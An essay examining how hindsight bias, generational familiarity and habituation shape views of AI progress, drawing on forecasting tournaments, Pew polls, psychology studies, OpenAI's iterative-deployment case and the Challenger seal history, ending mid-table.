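Suppose that in 2022 Ana and Ben each write down a 5 percent chance that an AI system will reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. A year after the medal, Ana says she had put the chance at about 40 percent. But she is still amazed by the result, and by any program that solves a problem she can't. Ben remembers his 5 percent and admits he was badly wrong. But when another system reaches the same standard, he doesn't read past the headline, because several systems did it last year.

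Ana has hindsight bias but has not changed her baseline, while Ben has changed his baseline but has no hindsight bias. If they find their old notes, only Ana will learn something from them. Fischhoff's students were like Ana. They spent less than half an hour on the questionnaire, so they had no time to get used to Gurkha victories.

The two errors also have different consequences. Ben may pay too little attention to the next advance, while Ana may trust her next forecast too much because she thinks her last one was good. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that people who remember few surprises in the past may face many in the future.

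### What forecasters wrote down

We can check whether advances in AI really were obvious when people recorded their forecasts beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organization that studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

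| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so a single result can't show that a forecast was unreasonable. The four results also aren't independent, since better language models probably helped with all of them. But other forecasters underestimated progress too. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), participants in a forecasting contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 considered the eventual best score on MATH, 50.3 percent, very unlikely. They underestimated progress again in his next contest.

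AI researchers' forecasts changed a lot even before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2016 and 2019. The researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to reach 13 of 18 milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. They expected it to do well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, 29.3 years earlier. Anyone who now says that the field always expected machines to be good at competition mathematics is overlooking how much its forecasts changed between the two surveys.

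The most recent large underestimate was in programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked a panel to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

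That set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader pointed out in a comment under the report that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. What AI could do had therefore improved less than the score had, and the next set may be harder. But the question is about the best score, so GPT-5.2's result guarantees that the 2026 figure will be at least 33 percent.

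These records show that many well-informed people did not expect the advances, but not that the same people now think they did. No published study seems to have measured hindsight bias about AI directly. Someone could do so by asking the 169 participants of the 2022 tournament to recall, without looking it up, the odds they gave AI of winning an Olympiad gold medal, and comparing their answers with their recorded forecasts. So far, the belief that hindsight makes AI's progress look obvious rests on experiments about other subjects.

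### "Nobody saw it coming"

People also make the opposite mistake of claiming that nobody expected an advance that some had forecast. AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 Hits 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro* described scores on the test as climbing "at a pace nobody saw coming". But the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters on the institute's panel had predicted at least 60 percent by 2030. They may not have expected 33 percent so soon, but they did expect fast progress.

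A better counterexample is a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering and gives human experts a score of 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was too low, at 62 percent against a result of 82 percent, and the forecast for a test of fixing software bugs was slightly too high. The forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

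Most of these people had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. It is not surprising that such a group did well in a year of fast progress, and its success does not show that the public or most experts could have done the same. If enough groups make predictions, one of them will be right by luck. It would be stronger evidence of skill if the same group were right for several years in a row.

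Optimists have also been wrong about AI many times. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes repeated cycles of confident prediction and disappointment since the 1950s, and cites technologies that proved much harder than many people had expected, such as self-driving cars and housekeeping robots. Hindsight can distort these cases too. Some of the leading researchers of the 1960s believed promises that are now easy to dismiss as obvious hype.

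*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find phrases in news stories that trigger cognitive biases, counts a story as showing hindsight bias if it presents an outcome as having been obvious all along. A story can still report that analysts were divided at the time and that one side proved right. By that standard, a fair report on the Olympiad medal would mention that experts in 2022 gave it about a one in twelve chance.

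### Inventions that seem obvious

Courts have a practical reason to care about hindsight, because in most countries an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field at the time. But a jury considers this question years later, with the finished invention in front of it.

In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) tested the effect of hindsight on mock jurors. Some considered only the problem and what people already knew when the inventor started work, while others also learned about the invention. Mandel concluded that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than it distorts other legal judgments. Explicitly warning jurors about the bias did not eliminate it.

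*Patently Non-Obvious II* then tested a safeguard that American courts were using, which was to ask whether anything in the earlier work had suggested combining known parts as the inventor did. It used a scenario that contained an explicit suggestion of this kind. Of the jurors who had not seen the invention, 49 percent thought a solution was obvious, compared with 85 percent of those who had. Explaining the courts' test to jurors did not help them ignore the invention.

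Lunney and Johnson, in *Not So Obvious After All*, question whether hindsight is such a serious problem for patent law. One problem with the evidence from mock jurors is that they are not engineers, while the legal test is whether a skilled engineer would have found the invention obvious. Jurors who hadn't seen the invention may have underestimated how easily an expert would think of it. Mandel's results show that seeing an invention changes people's answers a great deal, but they can't show which group's answers were more accurate.

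An advance in AI is usually an invention as well as an event, so the same effect may apply to it. Someone who has used a model that works through a problem before answering may find it hard to believe that researchers had to discover this method. Nobody seems to have run Mandel's experiment with ideas from AI research, although it would be easy. A researcher would describe an unsolved problem as it stood a few years ago and show the solution to only half of the participants.

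### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. When Salmen and colleagues asked participants who had just judged an event in hindsight to judge it again as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates fell. Mandel similarly proposed that jurors in patent trials consider the problem and the earlier work before they see the invention.

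Roese and Vohs conclude that people show less bias when they consider other possible explanations for an outcome. Someone looking at GPT-5.2's score could ask what might have caused the model to score 10 percent instead, or whether unusually easy problems had helped. This takes effort, and it can't recover what a person believed in 2025.

A dated forecast shows what someone expected before an advance happened. If Ana gave it a 5 percent chance but remembers saying 40, she can look up her forecast and correct herself. The METR researcher who underestimated progress in early 2026 could admit it a month later partly because she had published her numbers. Accounts written afterwards are a poor substitute, since researchers have found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles too.

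But a written forecast corrects only a person's memory of what they expected. Ana could read her note and still think that the medal had been inevitable and that she had been foolish to miss it. Or she could pick out the one forecaster who had been right and decide that everybody should have listened to him. The records are also limited to the questions that somebody thought to ask.

Removing hindsight bias altogether may also impair learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes people who learned some facts and then remembered their earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they had been. They also got better at estimating things they had not yet been asked about. If both changes come from the same updating of knowledge, the bias is partly a side effect of learning. Dated forecasts avoid this problem because people can learn from an outcome and still look up what they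 used to think.

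## Do people who grow up with a technology take it for granted?

Hindsight bias can distort only expectations that people once had. A child born in 2020 has no such expectations about talking machines, because computers have held conversations for almost as long as she can remember. According to a popular view, she will take these machines for granted in a way her parents never quite can.

The computer scientist Alan Kay turned this view into a slogan. In the version quoted in *Technology is*, he calls technology "all that stuff that wasn't around when we were born". Anything older, like the pencil, seems ordinary. The novelist Douglas Adams (1999) gave three rules in *How to Stop Worrying and Learn to Love the Internet*. Whatever exists when you are born is normal. Whatever is invented before you turn thirty is exciting, and you might make a career of it. Whatever is invented after that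 is "against the natural order of things", until it has been around for about ten years and turns out to be all right.

So even in Adams's joke, older people eventually come to accept new technology. Danny Hillis, who used to work with Kay, defined technology without mentioning birth dates, as "everything that doesn't work yet", according to The Technium's *Everything That Doesn’t Work Yet*. The internet is an example that supports Hillis, since the editors who stopped capitalizing the word in 2004 had mostly grown up without it. People can get used to a technology at any age, but growing up with it might still make a difference.

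### Digital natives

The best-known version of the generational claim comes from Marc Prensky, an American designer of educational games. In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants Part 1*, Prensky (2001) called students who had grown up surrounded by computers "digital natives" and their elders "digital immigrants". He later credited the idea to John Perry Barlow, who told governments in his 1996 declaration about cyberspace that their children were "natives in a world where you will always be immigrants".

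Prensky claims that young people find digital technology unremarkable and that they are skilled with it. Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008), in *The ‘digital natives’ debate*, found little support for the claim about skill. In a survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions, over 93 percent owned a computer, but only about 21 percent made their own content for the web. Bennett and colleagues thought there might be as much variation within the generation as between generations. Kirschner and De Bruyckere (2017), in *The myths of the digital native and the multitasker*, also concluded that growing up in a digital world doesn't by itself make anyone good at handling information.

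The claim that young people find technology unremarkable has had less scrutiny. Bennett and colleagues mention a writer who said in 2000 that young people no longer thought of computers as technology, but the support they describe for such statements is mostly personal testimony.

### Children who saw no pollution in Houston

The psychologist Peter Kahn has studied a similar question about nature. For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), Kahn and Friedman interviewed 72 first, third and fifth graders in a poor part of Houston, Texas. They asked what the children knew about environmental problems, whether they discussed them at home, and what they thought of polluting a waterway.

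Kahn (2015), in *Environmental Amnesia*, recalls that two thirds of a group of Houston children said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well, but only one third thought Houston had any. Houston was one of the most polluted cities in the United States, and on many days people could smell the oil refineries. Kahn argues that a child needs some experience of a cleaner place to recognize a polluted one, and these children had little.

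Kahn calls this environmental generational amnesia. It resembles the amnesia of the young fishers in the Gulf of California, but he thinks it is harder to cure. In an interview for Down To Earth's *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, he says people who later learn about environmental problems still judge them against what seemed normal in childhood. If he is right, historical records would correct what people know without changing what feels normal to them.

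The Houston study fits Kahn's explanation but doesn't establish it. It had no comparison group of children who had moved to Houston from somewhere cleaner, who should have been quicker to call the city polluted if he is right. Some children may not have connected a familiar smell with a word they had learned at school. According to University of Washington's *World gets bleaker for our children, contends psychologist*, Kahn found similar beliefs among children in the Brazilian Amazon and among children and young adults in Lisbon. In an abstract collected in University of Washington's *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, he calls the body of research consistent but "still modest".

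Moore found that adults' expectations of the weather keep changing, which is a reason to doubt that childhood sets a lifelong standard. But Moore measured what people mention, while Kahn is interested in what they consider healthy. Someone could stop remarking on mild winters and still believe that a proper winter has snow.

Kahn has extended his argument to technology. His group studied people's responses to a screen showing live views of nature in place of a window, to robot pets, and to a garden that people tended remotely. They concluded that these substitutes are better than nothing but not as good as real nature. Kahn worries that people who grow up with the substitutes will see them as good enough. By the same reasoning, children who have always had chatbots might not miss whatever the chatbots replaced. Nobody can check this yet, because the oldest children with no memory of a world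 before ChatGPT are still in primary school.

### Age, period and cohort

When 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds answer a survey differently, there are three possible reasons:

- **Age:** people change as they get older, whenever they were born.
- **Period:** something happens that changes everyone's answers at about the same time.
- **Cohort:** people born at about the same time share experiences that stay with them.

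Kay's slogan is a claim about cohorts. A single survey can't test it, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born in about 2001. Their answers may reflect their youth or their year of birth. Repeating the survey helps, but a difficulty remains. Suppose that concern about a technology depends on all three in the simplest way:

concern = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

Suppose a formula for predicting people's survey answers includes the terms a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year. Birth year is survey year minus age, so if we add 1 to a, subtract 1 from p and add 1 to c, the extra terms are age − survey year + birth year, which always equals zero. The new formula predicts the same answers as the old one, so we can't determine which is right from survey data, however much we collect.

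Researchers therefore have to make an assumption, for example that ageing has no effect on the answer. But the problem affects only steady trends. If all age groups suddenly change their answers in the same year, the cause is almost certainly an event around that time.

### Young Americans became more worried

Pew Research Center has asked people about AI in daily life for six years. The share of all adults who are more concerned than excited has been flat since 2023, but the age groups have moved in different directions. The table gives the percentage for each age group in the June 2026 survey and the earlier rounds.

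| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which looks like a period effect. It then rose another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Each group is much smaller than the whole sample, so changes of a few points may be noise, but these two changes are large.

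Many young adults must have changed their minds, because neither newcomers to the youngest group nor ageing can account for its increase in concern. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey, and they make up roughly five twelfths of the under-30s. If everyone else in the group had stayed at 31 percent, about 89 percent of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55 percent. Ageing would have added little, since in 2021 the share who were more concerned than excited was only three points higher among people in their thirties and forties than among people under 30.

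These people did not grow up with chatbots. The youngest were about 14 when ChatGPT came out and the oldest were in their mid-twenties, so by Adams's rules most of them should be excited. But the share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026, even though most people that age use chatbots.

The polls are compatible with the claim that young people find chatbots unremarkable, because that claim is about how much they notice chatbots and Pew asked how they feel. But the polls show that familiarity has not calmed young adults or adults in general.

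### Jobs and other reasons

One possible reason is fear for jobs. In 2024, 61 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years. By 2026, that share had risen to 73 percent, the largest increase of any age group. Over the same two years, this group's concern about AI rose by 16 points.

But expecting job losses is not enough to make people more concerned about AI. In 2026, 72 percent of adults aged 50 to 64 also expected fewer jobs, a slightly larger share than two years earlier, yet their concern about AI had fallen by nine points. Concern may depend on how much of their working life people have left. A woman of 60 can expect to retire before most of the losses arrive, whereas a student of 20 has to choose a career now. Adults over 65 are the least likely to expect job losses but remain among the most concerned about AI, so they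 must have other reasons.

Pew Research Center reports that young adults are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Most think it will make creativity and human connection harder to find. They are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that chatbots help it. Some of this concern may therefore come from using chatbots, in which case more familiarity would not reduce it.

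Laurin found that people resent a restriction more while it is only likely than once it is certain. Job losses from AI are still only likely, so if young people react to them in the same way, they might resent AI more now than they will once its effects on work are settled. No one has tested this.

### Comfortable with some uses

General questions about AI can also hide that people accept it for some purposes and not for others. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analyses a survey in which the journal *Nature* asked 3,785 PhD students how comfortable they were with using AI tools for five research tasks. The students were in science, engineering and medicine, came from 107 countries, and were surveyed in May and June 2025.

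| Task | Comfortable (%) | Uncomfortable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising scientific literature | 52 | 31 |
| Tracking scientific literature | 43 | 35 |
| Writing a research article | 31 | 50 |
| Designing experiments | 30 | 45 |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29 | 50 |

Angelini and Lyrvall then grouped students with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 44 percent of the students, was fairly comfortable with using AI to read the literature and much less comfortable with using it for writing, analysis or designing experiments. Another 34 percent were uncomfortable with nearly all uses, though less so for reading the literature. Sixteen percent were comfortable throughout, and 7 percent mostly answered "don't know".

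Students aged 34 or younger had about a third higher odds than older students of being in the group that was uncomfortable with AI throughout, rather than in the largest group. PhD students in their first two years, who had been able to use these tools from the start, did not differ reliably from those further on. This counts against the idea that people accept a tool more readily if it was available when they began, though two years is a short time.

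Frequent users were much less likely to be uncomfortable with nearly all uses of AI. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show whether using AI made students comfortable or comfortable students used it more. Since 16 percent of the students never used AI in their research, at least half of the 34 percent who were uncomfortable with nearly all uses sometimes used it anyway, like the graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed.

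The students volunteered for the survey, so the percentages may not hold for PhD students in general. Angelini and Lyrvall also point out that comfort is not the same as approval. A student may avoid AI for data analysis because she thinks it's wrong, doesn't trust the results, or has never tried it.

### Children and talking machines

Children's ideas about machines that talk were already flexible before chatbots spread. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (Kahn and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. An adult then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that the robot was intelligent, had feelings and deserved fair treatment, but also that people could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds attributed less to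 the robot than the younger children did.

Teenagers today seem to use AI heavily but with some reservations. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, programs that people talk to as they might to a friend. Seventy-two percent had tried one, and about a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. But half did not trust the programs' information and advice. Pew Research Center has also found that some teenagers worry about job losses.

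In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) conjecture that growing up with talking machines may affect the disorientation people feel when a machine unsettles their idea of what has a mind. They suggest that older adults grew up with a firmer line between persons and machines, while younger people have known speaking software since childhood. Younger people's criteria for what counts as a person or a machine may therefore have "less far to travel". They expect younger people to be readier to attribute a mind to an AI system, and older people to find it more upsetting if they change their view.

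They present this as a hypothesis that needs research. They cite some data in which younger people are more willing to say that present AI systems are sentient, but the difference could come from age as easily as from cohort. The 9-year-olds in Kahn's study granted the robot more than the 15-year-olds did, and all of them had grown up in nearly the same years. A better test would be to ask 15-year-olds the same questions now and a new group of 15-year-olds in ten years, and to ask people who had changed their minds how unsettling they found it.

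## Does getting used to technology protect people from shock?

Pollak and colleagues' conjecture about younger people resembles a broader belief, common among people who build AI, that a society suffers less harm if it meets a new technology early and gradually. The argument for it has roughly this form:

- People recover from change faster than they expect.
- People who use a technology learn what it can and cannot do.
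- When a technology arrives in small steps, institutions can correct their mistakes before the next step.
- Therefore early and gradual exposure reduces harm.

OpenAI has publicly argued for the claims about learning and correction. The claim about recovery comes from psychology. People rarely state it when they argue about AI, but it explains much of the argument's appeal.

### How long people expect to be unhappy

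Psychologists call people's predictions of their own feelings affective forecasts. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes several errors in these forecasts, including intensity bias, which is expecting feelings to be stronger than they turn out to be, and durability bias, which is expecting them to last longer than they do.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies of durability bias. In the first, students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never had a romantic breakup averaged 5.27 and predicted, on average, that they would be at 3.89 two months after a breakup. But the 36 students who had broken up with someone in the previous two months averaged 5.42, and the 302 with an older breakup averaged 5.46.

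Perhaps the students who had avoided breakups were the ones who would have taken them hardest. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked 57 people leaving a polling station in 1994 to predict how they would feel a month after the election for governor of Texas. Those who backed the losing candidate, Ann Richards, rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to fall to 4.07 if George W. Bush won. A month after he won, it was 5.33. They had also come to think better of Bush, which they had not expected, even though he had not yet taken office. The researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters by telephone, so the sample is small.

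Gilbert and colleagues think people overlook what they call the psychological immune system, the excuses and reinterpretations that make bad news bearable. In the last study, participants predicted that they would feel equally bad whether they lost a job opportunity through a fair or an unfair decision. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected unfairly were on average as happy as before, while the others still felt worse. An unfair decision is easier to dismiss, and by the same reasoning, a translator who can tell herself that the software translates badly may recover faster than one who can see that it translates well.

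These studies support the claim that people often recover faster than they expect, but they give little reason to prefer gradual change. The breakups and the election defeat were single events, and people coped well with them. Small steps might be harder to cope with in some respects. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the psychological immune system starts working only when a person is upset enough. The Happier Lives Institute's overview lists the "region-beta paradox", in which intense feelings fade sooner than mild ones. A worker whose job gets slightly worse with every software update might therefore stay unhappy for longer than one who has to find a new job at once, though nobody in these studies was in either position.

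People also need some dread of the future. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that someone who knew how well she could manage bad feelings might stop trying to prevent the things that cause them. They write that a creature that could always make itself content might "become happily extinct".

Recovery also depends on the event. The German panel studies found that people who lose their jobs often do not fully return to their earlier satisfaction, even after they find new work. Unemployment is one of the harms people most often expect from AI.

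### Does calm come from learning?

People worry less about technologies they know. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" over portable cameras, drones and wearable devices, in which concern faded as societies adapted, and suggests that some present worries about AI may fade too.

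One explanation is that people tried these things and found them harmless. The psychologist Orben (2020) gives a less flattering one in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. The title refers to Sisyphus, whom the gods in Greek myth condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever.

Orben begins with radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben notes that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

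In her account, such panics go through four stages. First, people see children spending time on something new and link it to a problem that already worries them, such as violence or depression. Politicians then gain attention by taking up the issue, and ask scientists for an answer. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the technology harms children in general, before they ask which children it harms and which uses are harmful. Finally, before they have useful answers, a newer technology becomes popular and everyone turns to that.

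People's calm about radio shows only that they stopped asking whether Preston was right. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, though, and people later blamed video games for it. Socrates said writing would make learners forgetful because they would stop using their memories. Hardly anyone complains about writing now, but it may still have weakened people's memories.

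Orben wrote before ChatGPT, and her cycle may work differently for a technology that keeps changing under the same name. Worry about chatbots that write essays could give way to worry about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, before anyone knows how the chatbots affected schools.

Some of the calm does come from learning. Posts on r/ChatGPT shifted from asking for guidance to reporting faults, and many of the graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed trusted the models less after seeing them fail. But these lessons were about the particular models people had used, and they could go out of date. Someone who discovered in 2023 that ChatGPT could not reliably do long multiplication was right, but that stopped being true within a couple of years.

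Experience can also mislead people when accidents are rare. The students in the app store experiment approved more risky apps over time, and none of them was harmed. A person who lets an AI agent run unsupervised a hundred times without trouble has some evidence that it is safe, but very little about a fault that appears once in ten thousand runs, or about the next model.

### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

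Iterative deployment, OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems in steps, depends on both kinds of learning, by users and by institutions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, says that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks for themselves, regulate it, and decide what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

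OpenAI later tied this case to a theory of how AI develops. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it used to think of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, people could learn little from earlier systems except how to be very careful. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019, when it at first held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

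Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this post. In fact, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than an alternative to it. Brundage also argued that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

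People disagree about whether critics must prove that a model is dangerous or the company must prove that it is safe. The first rule lets a company release a model whenever the evidence is unclear, while the second will hold back many models that would have been harmless. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" and says this is obvious in retrospect. But the caution may still have been reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew that GPT-2 would do little harm.

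In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that people soon go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote, meaning that people come to expect them as a minimum. He also wrote that progress always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back.

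Altman meant this to be reassuring, and as a description of attention it agrees with much of the evidence on moving baselines. But people can get used to each step without learning anything from it. A user who now expects a program to write a novel may understand no better than before how the program works or what it might do to publishing.

OpenAI made its latest case for iterative deployment in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). While a limited group of staff was using a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests and added safeguards before restoring limited access. OpenAI says this reinforced the value of that approach.

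That conclusion is fair for small, monitored releases, because OpenAI found the problem while few people had access and it could still switch the model off. But the public did not have the model, so it did not adjust to it. The episode also shows that experience with one system can mislead people about the next, because the earlier tests reflected what OpenAI had learned from earlier models. The company had warned in *How we think about safety and alignment* that such lessons are "useful but not definitive".

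### When the steps outrun the lessons

Institutions can correct a mistake before the next step only if they learn quickly enough. Suppose it takes two years to turn a problem with one model into a rule that companies must follow. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, roughly the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-5, the newest models will handle tasks about 11 times as long (2^(24/7)) by the time the rule takes effect. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as one report claimed in November 2026, they will handle tasks about 100 times as long. Task length is a poor measure of danger, and a good rule may suit stronger models too. Still, small steps are not enough if too many of them happen before institutions can learn from the first.

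OpenAI accepts part of this. Altman writes that society has to understand and integrate each new level of capability, which "requires time", and he expects periods when developers must solve serious problems before going further. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the last stages might come quickly, and that slowing down could be important to let society adapt. It also acknowledged that deployment could speed up "an unsafe race". Releasing a model is meant to give society time to adapt, but if the release makes rivals hurry, some of that time is lost.

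Wide use also makes mistakes harder to correct. Orben quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, "it is no longer easily controlled". The rest of society has adjusted to it, so changing it requires many other changes. When a technology is new, it is easier to change, but people do not yet know what to change. Gradual public release helps them find out, but each step also gives more people a reason to resist correction.

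OpenAI met this resistance in August 2025, when protests from users who had grown attached to GPT-4o helped to bring the model back.

Officials may not even try to control a new technology. Orben cites a study in which 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. Her proposals, many of which come from Collingridge, would make it easier to correct problems. Governments could favour technologies that are flexible and easy to fix, even at some extra cost. A "science court" of experts could recommend a policy before the evidence is complete, while other researchers watched the results and said when to change it, so that rules would be revised in use as products are under iterative deployment.

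### Can people adjust on their own?

Companies control how fast AI models arrive, but individuals have to do most of the adjusting. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) asked technology experts whether individual adjustment will be enough. Their centre at Elon University invited more than 4,000 people to respond between December 2025 and February 2026, and 386 answered at least one question.

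Of these, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. Asked how resilient people would be to that change, 45 percent said only a little or not at all, and about half said somewhat to very. Most thought that individual grit and adapting after the fact would not be enough. They wanted institutions to act first, for example through independent safety audits before a system's release and a right to contest algorithms' decisions. Most contributors to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, a chapter of the same report, thought that without such reform people would passively accept machines' advice and judgment.

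Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to do so, so the percentages describe only those who replied. The experts might also be underestimating how well people cope, which is the mistake that Gilbert and colleagues found. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who took part, does not expect a crisis. He thinks people will rise to the challenge of AI, as they have to earlier challenges, because of their "remarkable coping capabilities".

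But many of the experts worried about a problem that coping cannot fix. They expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient. If AI narrows which jobs, loans or opinions a person sees without her noticing, she may never feel the distress that would trigger her psychological immune system. Her calm therefore doesn't show that she has kept control of her life.

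### Which changes the argument covers

If all three premises hold, a technology does less harm when it arrives gradually than when it arrives suddenly. The argument gives no reason to think that the technology should arrive at all, so someone who opposes the technology could accept every step.

How much harm gradual release prevents depends on when problems appear. Suppose that a company releases four models with capabilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and that a flaw does harm in proportion to capability until someone fixes it. If the flaw is present from the start and the company fixes it after the first release, the harm is 1 unit. A company that released only the strongest model would have caused 8. But if the flaw appears only in the strongest model, both companies cause 8 units of harm, and the customers of the gradual one may be more trusting because the first three models gave no trouble.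 (The numbers are invented.)

The argument therefore works best when failures come early, are visible, and are easy to repair. New York's schools, for example, banned ChatGPT but lifted the ban within about four months, and the mistake did little harm. The argument works badly for harm that people stop mentioning but still feel, as apparently happened with Americans and extreme weather, and for lasting losses such as unemployment.

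Getting used to a technology does not protect people when the first serious accident is too large to learn from. Altman himself gives the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Years of practice with weaker chatbots would not make anyone immune to the pathogen. The defences he proposes would work against any pathogen, but only if someone builds them before the first outbreak.

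## How do organizations come to accept warning signs as normal?

The case for releasing AI in steps assumes that people learn the right lesson from each step. NASA launched space shuttles 24 times before it lost a shuttle. On many of those flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and each time the crew returned safely. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

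The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying how NASA had come to accept the damage to the seals. She called the process the normalization of deviance: an organization gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards because no disaster has followed. It differs from habituation, which weakens attention. NASA's engineers kept inspecting the seals, measuring the damage and writing memos about it, but their organization became willing to approve more damage.

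### Five years of damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint, and the second was meant as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

Engineers knew about a problem with the joints in the space shuttle's boosters before the shuttle first flew. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 test showed that the joints bent open under pressure instead of closing. In a January 1978 memo, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, warned that a leak could cause "catastrophic failure". In a second memo a year later, they called the defence of the design by Thiokol, the manufacturer, completely unacceptable. The commission found no reply to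 either memo.

In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. Its rules required a reliable backup, so it waived the rule in March 1983. Many managers still assumed the second ring would work.

| Launch | Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | STS-2 | The first erosion of a ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Did not raise it at the review for the next flight |
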